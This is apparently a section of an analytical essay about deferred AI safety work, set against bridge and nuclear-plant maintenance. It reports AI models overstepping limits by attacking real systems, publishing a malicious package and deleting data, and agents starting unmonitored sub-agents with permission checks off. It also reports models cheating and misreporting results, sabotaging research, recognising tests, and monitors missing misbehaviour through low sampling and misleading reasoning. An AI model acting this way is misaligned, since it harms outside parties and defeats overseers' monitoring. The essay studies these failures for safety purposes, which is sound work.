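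The result changed when the researchers generated text differently. They had marked harmful passages with a special tag, so that a program could steer the model away from any continuation likely to lead to the tag. This worked best when the tags were present from the start of training. Starting safety work early also did not make the models less capable. They averaged 37.2 percent on general tests when the work began at the start of training and 35.6 percent when it began 60 percent of the way through.

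Starting earlier also gives a model more safety text, which makes it hard to separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity. Sam and colleagues point out that more safety text did not consistently produce a safer model, so quantity cannot be the whole explanation. Scale is a larger uncertainty, because frontier models are far bigger than the ones in these experiments and nobody appears to have published the same comparison at their size.

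None of these pretraining studies measures how the cost of a repair changes with delay, but they do show that it may jump once pretraining is finished. Suppose that a pretraining run costs $200 million and that filtering the data beforehand adds $2 million. If the developer decides after the run that it needs a filtered model, it must pay $202 million for a new one, about a hundred times what filtering would have added to the first run. It could add a safeguard to the existing model for far less, but that would be a different repair and possibly a weaker one.

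Unlike the owner of a bridge, the developer will probably build a replacement within months anyway, and it can filter the data for that next model at the ordinary price of about $2 million. The high price applies only to repairing the present model, which the developer may prefer to retire without ever paying for the repair. Users and bystanders still bear the risk until the model is retired, and an open-weight model may stay in use for years after its developer has replaced it.

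Developers may also be able to design models so that later repairs take less work. Anthropic has described a method for storing dangerous knowledge in a limited set of a model's parameters, where engineers can remove it after training. In July 2026 it presented a related method that stores such knowledge in modules that engineers can switch on or off. A plant designer similarly puts a hatch beside a part that will need attention. But builders have to install the hatch during construction, and a developer that leaves out the modules during pretraining cannot easily add them later.

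### Work with no known repair

For some postponed safety work, the cost of doing it now can't be compared with the cost of doing it later, because nobody knows how to do it. In *Position*, Wallich and Douglas call this kind of gap "paydown unknown". A developer can still record the gap and estimate the exposure.

Proof that a model has no hidden aims is one example, and interpretability researchers have made progress towards it. They can train a probe, a simple program that reads a model's internal activity, to tell harmful text from safe text. Sam and colleagues used this technique to compare their models. Researchers can also change the activity while the model is running, a technique called activation steering. According to Anthropic, researchers have trained models to answer questions in ordinary language about their own internal activity, and have built adapters that make a model report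 behaviours it learned in fine-tuning.

These tools can find some faults, but in 2026 they still cannot show that a model has none. Researchers often test them on models in which they have planted a hidden behaviour, such as the 56 models in Anthropic's AuditBench collection, so they know what the tool should find. Nobody knows in advance what faults an ordinary model has, so a search that finds nothing could mean that the model is sound or that the tool missed something. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that the company wanted interpretability to detect most problems in models reliably by 2027. This is a research goal, so developers cannot count on having such tools by then.

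Making models reliably resist manipulated inputs is another unsolved problem. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that altering an image too slightly for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify it. Attackers can now manipulate language models with text, for example by adding a string of odd characters that a program has optimised to defeat refusals. When Sam and colleagues attacked their models this way, changing when safety training began made no noticeable difference if the models generated text normally, but it did help if the researchers used the harmful-content tags to guide the output.

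Developers can reduce this risk without solving the underlying problem. Anthropic reported in 2025 that experts had spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype of its classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguard on many different requests. Newer versions need far less compute, so a company that had waited a year could have bought the protection for much less money. But withstanding one group of testers does not guarantee that a safeguard will withstand the next, and defences can stop working as attackers adapt.

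It is unclear whether these unsolved problems will become easier or harder, because there are influences in both directions and neither has been measured. Better tools and shared discoveries could make the problems easier to solve. But the models that need the solutions are also changing. Wallich and Douglas warn that many current safety measures do not scale to more advanced and less transparent systems, so a method that would have worked on this year's models may fail on next year's.

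Waiting for a discovery also works only if someone else is looking for it. One developer can save money by letting universities and competitors pay for the research, but if every developer does this, the price may not fall. Postponing a roof repair doesn't carry this risk, because roofing methods already exist.

### The case for letting AI do the work later

The strongest reason to expect lower costs is that AI systems are starting to do safety research themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that a shortage of human researchers holds back work on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), leaving them with more promising ideas than people to pursue them. If a developer could rent AI researchers by the hour, as it rents compute, it could clear part of its safety backlog without finding scarce human experts.

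They tested this on a problem known as weak-to-strong supervision, in which a small model labels training examples for a larger, more capable one. The challenge is to make the larger model do better than the small model that taught it. This matters because people may one day need to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The researchers scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the small model's performance and what the larger model could achieve with correct labels. A score of 0 means no improvement on the small model, and 1 means the method closed the whole gap.

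Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that two human researchers spent seven days improving methods from earlier work and reached a score of 0.23. A group of Claude agents then worked for five days, or 800 hours of combined work, and reached 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including model training. The models were small, with 4 billion parameters in the student and half a billion in the teacher. A program could score every attempt, but many safety problems don't have such a clear score.

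In August 2026 Anthropic reported a broader experiment in which Claude worked separately on ten kinds of failure, including deception, privacy violations, reward hacking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each one, Claude read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a model and measured the result on several public tests. Anthropic did not allow Claude to copy its own trained behaviour into the model it was training, and rejected methods that damaged general abilities. A monitoring agent read each proposal before Claude could run it.

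The researchers measured success as the share of the "safety gap" that Claude closed. For example, raising a model's safety test score from 40 to 91 out of 100 would gain 51 of the 60 missing points, or 85 percent of the gap. Across the ten failures, Claude closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap. Its best methods also worked on tests Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one it had practised on.

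Anthropic compared Claude with 28 human safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to devise a method. On deception, Claude closed 85 percent of the gap on average, while six experienced researchers averaged 20 percent. But Anthropic also says that Claude's best method for deception performed only 20 percent better than the best human proposal, so at least one person came fairly close. Claude could learn from more than 150 attempts in a single run, while the humans could not test and revise their ideas. Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the paper on the experiment, reports that starting Claude from human ideas did not improve its results.

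In a separate trial that was closer to a real repair, Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet had most of its usual alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released version of Opus 4.8. The best method used just over 2,000 training examples, which Anthropic says made it roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure.

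This is the best evidence that some safety work takes less effort if postponed. The repair to Sonnet 5 was made after pretraining and took little time. But the model's score covers only the failures that Anthropic measured, while the normal procedure has to prepare a model for far more situations. Anthropic also did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. If they did not, the developer would have to keep repeating the quick repair or replace it with a more durable one.

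Anthropic acknowledges that some rare or newly discovered failures have no benchmark, and that accepted methods may have damaged abilities it did not test. Of the two full accounts, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* makes a general claim in its title, while the paper's title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. The narrower claim fits the evidence better. Claude became good at mitigating failures that people had already learned to measure, but this does not show that it could find a failure nobody had thought of.

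### Harm during the wait

Waiting can be a bad choice even if it makes the repair cheaper. Suppose that human researchers could correct a fault today for $150,000, and that automated researchers will be able to do it for $20,000 in a year. Waiting would save the developer $130,000. But if there is a 1 percent chance that the fault does $50 million of harm during that year, the expected harm is $500,000, nearly four times the saving. Waiting would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm were below 0.26 percent.

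A later repair also cannot reverse some kinds of harm. A developer cannot recall weapons instructions that a user has copied, or the weights of a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The argument for waiting is much stronger if the developer also postpones the release, or limits what the model may do until the work is finished. The developer then gets the cheaper repair without exposing the public to the fault. But it loses revenue, which it usually postponed the safety work to avoid.

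The automated researchers must also be trustworthy. Claude sometimes cheated in Anthropic's August experiment. A monitor found attempts in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, or 2.4 percent. Anthropic says Claude can cheat by taking answers from a remote system or reporting only favourable results. The monitor was Opus 4.8, apparently the same model that had done much of the research. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

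There is evidence for this concern outside the experiment. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic found that models could subtly sabotage machine learning research without a simple monitor noticing. In July 2026 they described frontier models from several developers that sabotaged code and falsified labels meant for monitoring AI. These were case studies, so they do not show how often a working research assistant would behave this way, which a developer that plans to hand over its safety backlog would need to know.

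Honest AI helpers could also produce a false sense of safety. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that much alignment research consists of "fuzzy" tasks with no clear test of success. An example would be deciding whether several encouraging experiments show that a model has no hidden aims. Such work is hard for people to check, whether a human or an AI does it, so mistakes may remain in the final safety assessment.

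Bowkis and colleagues are especially worried about mistakes that many researchers share. Suppose that each of five reviewers has a 20 percent chance of missing a flaw. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2^5, or about 1 in 3,000. If the reviewers are five copies of one model with the same blind spot, the chance could stay close to 1 in 5. Human researchers also share assumptions, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* makes a plausible case that errors in automated research will be harder to detect.

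Automated researchers may help with this problem too. The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* points out that they could do a lot of experimental work on methods for checking AI systems. A developer could begin with results that humans can verify, then use them to supervise harder work. This is a reason to start using automated researchers now, under close supervision, rather than leave the whole backlog until they improve. A developer that waited would then need checking methods it had not yet built.

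Even if AI systems make safety research cheaper, the backlog may not shrink, because they also speed up the work that needs checking. If the cost of each safety review halves but the number of reviews required triples, total spending on reviews rises by 50 percent.

### Which kinds of work become more expensive

The added cost of postponing safety work probably differs by task. Apart from the fall in the cost of classifiers, these are judgements from indirect evidence, because hardly anyone has measured what the same AI safety task costs both early and late.

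| Postponed work | Likely interest | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Running an existing test on an unchanged model | Near zero | The test needs about the same compute and staff next month |
| Correcting an isolated software fault before launch | Near zero | Menzies and colleagues found no consistent increase across phases |
| Changing a model or safeguard that customers have built on | Positive | Every repair has to work with more outside systems |
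| Removing dangerous knowledge from a finished model | Positive, with a large step after pretraining | The most durable known method requires a new pretraining run |
| Installing classifiers against known misuse | Negative so far | Developers have found versions that need much less compute |
| Correcting a behaviour that good tests can measure | Probably negative | Automated researchers can try many repairs cheaply |
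| Proving that a model has no hidden aims | Unknown | No accepted method exists |
| Making a model dependably resistant to manipulated inputs | Unknown | Developers can reduce the risk but cannot remove it |

A developer with too few staff should consider both the harm that could occur during a delay and how much harder the work would become. Testing whether a model helps with biological weapons may take the same effort before and after launch, but it should come first because a test after launch comes too late for anyone harmed in the meantime. Growing difficulty matters more for choices that harm nobody immediately but soon become hard to reverse, such as which text to remove from the next pretraining run. That choice can easily seem less urgent than it is, because no user is at risk while the developer is making it.

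## How safety goes out of date without physical wear, and who can see it

A trained model does not corrode as steel does. If a developer saved a copy of a model's parameters a year ago, the numbers are the same today. An engineer could fairly object that this ends the comparison with maintenance, because a model that is dangerous now was already dangerous when the developer tested it. On this view, the developer may have tested the model badly but has nothing to maintain.

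The objection also applies to inspection. An inspector can see rust, cracks and leaks, but even if AI safety could go out of date, there would be nothing to see, because a model with a safety gap looks exactly like a model without one.

### Software ageing

The computer scientist David Parnas dealt with the first half of this objection in *Software Aging*, a 1994 conference talk. He imagined a critic who says that software is a kind of mathematics, and that mathematics doesn't decay. The critic argues that a theorem that was correct 200 years ago will be correct tomorrow, and that a program found to be wrong in 100 years must have been wrong when it was written.

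Parnas agreed with all of this but thought it irrelevant, because the purpose a program serves and the setting people use it in both change. A program from the 1960s would run as well as ever on its original machine, but hardly anyone would want to use it. He said a program ages when its owners fail to update it as users' needs change, or when programmers update it without understanding the original design, so that each change makes the next one harder.

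Anthropic's products show that a model's safety also depends on its setting. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical parameters, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's latest risk assessment. Fable 5, which Anthropic offers to the public, has classifiers that block a wider range of requests. Mythos 5 has fewer classifiers, and only invited organisations may use it. This restriction would be pointless if safety depended on the parameters alone.

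The setting can also improve. A developer can make an old model safer by adding a better monitor, without changing the model's parameters. But the setting can get worse even if nobody does anything.

### What changes around an unchanged model

Developers often give a model new tools after testing it. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute ran cybersecurity tests in which it deliberately gave AI agents access to the internet. Wright (2026) reports in *AI Round-Up* that the agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, including an attempt to slip malicious code into a real software project by deceiving its developer. Without internet access, Mythos 5 could not have reached a real person. A test in a sealed environment might have revealed that it was willing to try, but only if someone had designed the test to check for that.

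Inputs also get longer. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 with a limit of 200,000 tokens and raised it to a million that August. Longer inputs can matter for safety. *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, a 2024 Anthropic paper, reported that one kind of attack failed in short prompts but worked consistently in very long ones, so a test that used only short prompts would have missed it.

People also learn to get more out of an existing model by giving it better instructions, letting it check its own work or training it a little further. In a 2023 survey of such techniques, Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated that most improved results on the relevant tests as much as using five times the training compute would have, and some as much as using twenty times. The techniques typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training. The survey drew on published techniques, which are probably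 the more successful ones, and it predates current models. Still, it gives some idea of what OpenAI may have missed when it reportedly skipped fine-tuning tests on its newer models.

Safety measures can also go out of date because attackers learn. In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences for language models, most of which had let almost no attacks through in their inventors' own tests. Most of the 12 failed more than 90 percent of the time against attackers who adapted to each defence. The researchers were experts with plenty of computing power, so an ordinary criminal would probably do worse. But the earlier results were now almost worthless as evidence, even though the defences had not changed between the two sets of tests.

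AI also lets attackers work faster and against more targets with fewer resources, according to a report on misuse of Anthropic's models up to August (Anthropic, 2026). Closing one security gap can also put more pressure on another. As developers make it harder to copy a model's abilities through ordinary use, stealing its parameters becomes relatively more attractive, so the same security measures have to withstand more determined attackers.

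Tests can become too easy. When researchers introduced Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, in 2024, the best model solved 17.5 percent of them. By February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved close to 100 percent when it had several attempts at each. A developer can use a low score to support a claim that its model is not capable enough to be dangerous. The old model's score is unchanged, but once every new model gets nearly full marks, the developer needs a harder test or a different argument.

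Anthropic has had this problem with its own research. It monitors whether AI is doubling the pace of its progress, and said in August 2026 that this had not happened. But SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) quotes the company as "less confident in this assessment" than before, because its best internal tests could not keep up with its models. Once a model reaches the top of a test's range, the test can't measure further improvement.

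### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

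When researchers discover that a model can recognise tests, they have to discount the good results they already have, even though the model has not changed. It might have behaved well only when it thought somebody was watching.

Anthropic found a different version of the problem when it simulated an incident in which Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of 150 runs. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 did so in 31 percent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent. In every harmful run, the model had said that the situation was fake in some way. About a quarter of the time, Mythos 5 accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. These models behaved worse when they thought they were in a test, and Anthropic suspects that training in so many simulated environments may have biased them towards thinking so.

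The models were right that the recreation was a simulation, so their behaviour there is weak evidence of what they would do if they believed the situation was real. An automated auditor was also trying to provoke them, which probably raised the percentages.

The company's latest safety assessment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic holds that this only partly undermines its tests. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) disagrees, arguing that test recognition would undermine the tests far more if a model were dangerously misaligned. This is a strong point, since the tests are mainly meant to detect such a model. An aligned model would produce much the same results whether or not it recognised the tests.

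### When an evaluation expires

An elevator's inspection certificate has an expiry date because cables and brakes wear out at a fairly predictable rate. An AI evaluation has no predictable lifetime because it goes out of date when something the testers assumed stops being true, which could happen in a few days or a few years.

Suppose that a developer sends its model 3,000 requests typical of its users, and the model gives dangerous help in none of them. By a standard statistical rule, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 3,000, or 0.1 percent. This holds only if later requests resemble the ones in the test. Six months later the developer connects the model to a new tool, and a tenth of all requests now use it. If f is the failure rate on those requests, the upper limit on the overall failure rate is now:

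0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × f

The limit is unchanged if f is also 0.1 percent, but if f is 20 percent, it rises to about 2.1 percent, 21 times what the developer thought. The developer cannot tell from the old test which value is closer to the truth, because the test contained no requests of the new kind. Attackers make the problem worse because they will look for the kind of request on which the model fails most often and send only that kind.

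Some safety assessments already state when they stop applying. In its pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) set out the conditions under which the analysis would cover a later model, and found that Claude Opus 4.1 met them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), an outside check on part of Anthropic's February risk report, covers Opus 4.6 and less capable models. When METR published the review in May, it already did not cover Anthropic's most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had introduced a month earlier.

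A new model is easy to notice because it has a new name, but attackers can improve, or customers can start using a model for something else, without any announcement. Bridge owners order an extra inspection after unpredictable events such as a flood or a collision. A developer could similarly record the tools, input lengths, safeguards and known attacks that a test assumed, and repeat the test when any of them changes, because its safety claim would otherwise rest on outdated evidence.

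### The Fern Hollow Bridge

Expired evidence would be less of a worry if people could see the danger growing, as they can with a rusting bridge, though seeing it doesn't always prevent a collapse. Pittsburgh's Fern Hollow Bridge fell about 100 feet into a park early on 28 January 2022, with a bus and several cars on it. People were injured, but nobody died.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major US transport accidents, published its report on the bridge in 2024. The bridge was made of weathering steel, which normally protects itself by forming a stable layer of rust. Blocked drains let water run down the legs and collect with debris at the bottom, keeping the steel there too wet for that layer to form. A plate in one leg corroded until it failed, and the bridge collapsed.

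Inspectors had rated the bridge as poor since 2011, and their reports repeatedly recommended maintenance and repairs. The Board attributed the collapse to the city's failure to act on those recommendations. Passersby could see the decay too, and in 2018 a resident posted a photograph of a brace under the bridge that had rusted through.

The Board also criticised the poor quality of the inspections. Engineers had miscalculated how much weight the bridge could carry, and correct calculations would have led the city to close it. The rust was plainly visible, but the inspectors had not worked out how close the bridge was to collapse. Most of the fault still lay with the owner, which knew of the damage and left it unrepaired. This is deferred maintenance in the ordinary sense, unlike the two AI cases below, in which the company did not know it had a problem.

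### Eleven months without biological screening

Since May 2025, Anthropic has used classifiers to stop its newer models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. In August 2026 it disclosed that, until April 2026, these classifiers had not covered the platforms on which contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes this in detail and quotes the risk report.

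The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. With the record still running, a reviewer could have noticed a growing list of alarming requests. Without it, a reviewer could have found the fault only by going back through the raw conversations.

Their employers had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic says many of these companies could not have screened out even a fairly unsophisticated attacker. It thinks someone who wanted to misuse the models could probably have got a job at one of them.

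Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the conversations for harmful biology. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have served either a harmful or a legitimate purpose.

This is reassuring, especially because most of the conversations were short and Anthropic believes that real help with a weapon would take many exchanges. It is not proof, because people read only what Sonnet 5 had flagged and would not have seen anything it missed. The exposure from this safety debt was probably small, but Anthropic had no way of knowing that while the gap was open.

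The gap went unnoticed. Nothing in the published account suggests that anyone scheduled the screening and then put it off. Anthropic published a risk report in February 2026, nine months into the gap, that did not consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk and rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low". Anthropic has since corrected that rating to "low". The February models had not changed in the meantime, but the company had learned that one of its assumptions about them was false.

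Anthropic concludes more broadly that it probably has other gaps of this kind that it doesn't know about. That seems right, because one fault that obscured the evidence of itself for eleven months is a reason to expect more, though a company can't say how many faults it hasn't found.

### Claude's access to outside systems

Anthropic's other late discovery involved actual harm. In cybersecurity tests built by an outside company, Claude models were supposed to break into practice targets inside a sealed environment. The instructions said there was no internet connection, but a configuration error had left one open. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to real systems in three incidents. In the most serious, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its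 name with the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic started looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure in the breach of Hugging Face. US Representative Greg Casar (2026) pointed this out in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and added that nothing in the company's answers suggested it would ever have found the incidents on its own.

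Three months was an underestimate. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had left out the batch that contained this incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan. Anthropic found no other case as serious.

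This gap also went unnoticed. Nobody at Anthropic appears to have known about the open connection and postponed closing it. But it went unnoticed partly because Anthropic chose a low sampling rate for its monitoring, which saves compute. According to rud.is, Anthropic's automated monitor checked only 0.2 percent of the category of internal traffic in which the incidents happened.

Low sampling was not the only weakness. Anthropic later ran several safeguards on the records of the first three incidents to see what they would have caught. These included the classifier that blocks dangerous actions in the auto mode of Claude Code, a product for programmers, and the offline monitor, which reviews internal activity after the fact.

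| Model involved | Actions that auto mode would have blocked | What the offline monitor would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66 percent | Flagged about 1 percent of actions, so probably missed the incident |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55 percent | Flagged about 50 percent of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7 percent | Flagged the incident, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm it had caused |

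The monitor did badly on Mythos 5 because it read the model's written reasoning, which repeatedly described the environment as simulated, and accepted that description. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the share of flagged actions rose to about 50 percent.

A rough calculation shows how the two weaknesses combine. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, and the monitor has a 0.2 percent chance of checking each one and flags 1 percent of those it checks. If the actions are independent, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − (1 − 0.002 × 0.01)^1000, or about 2 percent. If the monitor ignored the reasoning and flagged 50 percent of the actions it checked, the chance would be about 63 percent. Checking every action would raise it further. Anthropic says it has since extended this monitoring to nearly all internal use of AI agents. It also says its new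 monitors can stop a run as it happens and reliably catch this behaviour.

### What the pre-release audit missed

Anthropic audits its models for harmful tendencies before release, but admits that these audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had never tested the conditions that mattered, which were a cybersecurity exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real.

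Anthropic already had some of the missing evidence. All four incidents happened during cybersecurity tests of a kind that the company regularly runs before a release, so it had the transcripts on file while its auditors looked for bad behaviour elsewhere.

Anthropic's explanation of the incidents also went out of date. In July the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed their targets were part of a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way, disregarding strong evidence that the internet was real. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 record and made it clearer that the environment was not simulated, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

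Anthropic made one deliberate decision that may have contributed. It had some early training environments designed to teach a model to accept failure when it can't complete a task without breaking the rules, and it trained one version of Mythos 5 with them and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on safety tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now calls the decision a mistake based on imperfect information.

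In a later experiment, Anthropic continued training a half-finished Mythos 5 with a broader set of such environments. The resulting model's median score for biased reasoning was 2, compared with 4 for the released version, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. This suggests Anthropic was right to regret leaving environments out, although the experiment did not use the same set. Anthropic knew that leaving them out involved a trade-off between safety and usefulness, so that decision was much closer to a deferral than the open internet connection was.

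### Who can see a gap

These cases show that AI safety failures can leave visible evidence. The transcripts of the attacks existed from the day they happened. The UK's AI Security Institute found its own runaway agents by watching the internet traffic leaving its network, and Wright reports that it contained the incident within about an hour. Network traffic is also useful to watch because it shows what a model did, whatever the model wrote about its reasons. In his September letter, Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected network logs from the tests that went wrong. He said the company had not answered this question when he first raised it.

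Without such records, people may learn of a gap only from the damage. In another incident in the risk report, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive group of computers. Old instructions that nobody had revisited caused it to start other agents with their permission checks switched off. This is an example of the ageing that Parnas described. The monitoring did not cover these agents. One of them deleted a large number of computing jobs, which is how people discovered the problem, according to rud.is. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

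The bigger difference from a bridge is who can look for problems. Anyone could walk under the Fern Hollow Bridge, but Anthropic's transcripts and settings were on its own computers. An outsider could not have found the screening gap by using Claude, because the public versions had their classifiers on. Other developers may have similar gaps, and the public would not know unless those developers looked for them and published the results.

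Independent reviewers have only recently begun to gain access to companies' internal material. In October, METR examined the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call the review "relatively lightweight" and say it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. Reviewers in this position can judge whether a company's argument makes sense, but they can't check it against the company's logs. The section METR examined also did not cover biological screening, which has its own chapter.

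METR's separate investigation of the four hacking incidents should be more thorough. Under the agreement, its staff may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who are free to share confidential information. The initial term is eight weeks, but Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs.

The objection is right that a model's parameters don't decay, but the evidence that they are safe to use can still expire. Its point about inspection holds in a weaker form. A gap in AI safety usually has no outward sign that a stranger could notice by chance, as the Pittsburgh resident did, so a developer has to keep the right records and pay somebody to search them. Pittsburgh already had years of inspection reports and needed to spend money on repairs, whereas Anthropic needed to spend more on looking for problems. Looking would not have been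 enough by itself, though, if staff had noticed a warning sign and nobody had passed it on, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach.

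## How neglected work turns into an accident

Many faults show signs before they cause a failure. A worn bearing vibrates, and a cracked pipe may drip for months before it bursts. Maintenance engineers call the time between the first detectable sign and the failure the P-F interval, short for potential failure and functional failure. To be sure of catching a fault in time, owners have to leave less time than this between inspections.

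If a bearing begins to vibrate eight weeks before it seizes, a technician who checks it every twelve weeks has only a two-thirds chance of visiting during the warning period. Checking every eight weeks guarantees one visit in that period, but it may come on the last day, when it is too late to order a new bearing. Checking every four weeks guarantees two visits, the first of which leaves at least four weeks for the repair. If the technician has an independent 20 percent chance of missing the vibration on each visit, the chance of missing it on both is 4 percent.

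The length of the warning also depends on how people check for faults. A vibration sensor might detect a failing bearing eight weeks before it seizes, while a technician feeling the casing by hand might notice only in the last few days. An owner who puts off buying the sensor has to inspect much more often or accept that some bearings will seize without warning.

### Failure rates that change with age

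Engineers often describe how the risk of failure changes as a part gets older with the Weibull failure rate, named after the Swedish engineer Waloddi Weibull:

h(t) = (k/λ)(t/λ)^(k−1)

Here t is the age of a part and h(t) is the failure rate among parts that have lasted to that age. λ sets the timescale, since about 63 percent of parts fail by age λ, and k determines whether the failure rate falls, stays level or rises with age. The table shows the rate for parts with a λ of ten years.

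| Value of k | Failures per year per 100 surviving parts, at age 2 | At age 8 | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.2 | 5.6 | Manufacturing defects, which show up early |
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | Chance events, such as a nail in a tyre |
| 3 | 1.2 | 19.2 | Wear |

Replacing a part on a schedule makes sense only if k is above 1. If k equals 1, a new part is as likely to fail as the old one, and if k is below 1, the new part is more likely to fail. Postponing a replacement is therefore dangerous mainly when parts wear out, and an owner with good records can estimate how quickly the danger grows.

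Age is a much weaker guide to the risk from an AI system. Some software follows the first row of the table, because users find many of its faults soon after launch. But a frontier developer replaces its models every few months, and the new model may be able to do things the old one couldn't.

### A jump in risk when a better model arrives

The UK's AI Security Institute measures one such ability with a simulated company network. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance, and would take a human expert more than a full working day. In research published in March 2026, the institute tested models released over the previous eighteen months, giving each 10 million tokens. GPT-4o, the oldest, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. Some models got further with more tokens, but none completed all 32 steps.

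In April the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6 on a larger budget than before. But the share of attempts that ended in a complete takeover had risen from zero to 30 percent, about two months after the release of Opus 4.6. With only ten attempts, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The simulated network also had no defenders, which makes it easier to attack than a well-run company's network.

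A long chain of steps can turn a gradual improvement into a sudden one. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and the attacker must succeed at all of them, with the same chance of success at each. If that chance is 90 percent, the whole attack succeeds about 3 percent of the time. At 95 percent it succeeds 19 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, 72 percent of the time. Real steps vary in difficulty, but the example shows how a model can go from nearly harmless to dangerous without a large change in skill.

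A barrier that was adequate for one model may fail against the next, even if nobody has neglected the barrier. The nearest equivalent is a sound bridge whose load doubles overnight. Inspecting the steel more often would not help much. The owner needs to check that the bridge can carry the new load before letting traffic across, and a developer similarly needs to test its barriers before running a more capable model behind them.

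### Slow corrosion at Davis-Besse

Machines, like AI systems, can fail suddenly, even when the damage has built up over years. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a football-sized hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten away more than six inches of steel over several years. Only a stainless steel liner, roughly a third of an inch thick, still held back water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure. The designers had added the liner to resist corrosion, not to hold the pressure, and it had begun to bulge.

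There had been signs for years. An inspection in 2000 had found rust-coloured deposits on the lid, and fine rust particles clogged the air filters so quickly that workers had to keep changing them. In August 2001, after other plants found cracked nozzles, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked the owners of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for the end of March. The commission's staff had drafted an order to close the plant, but they agreed to let it run until 16 February, nearly seven weeks past the deadline. The commission's inspector general later found that the staff had made that decision largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown.

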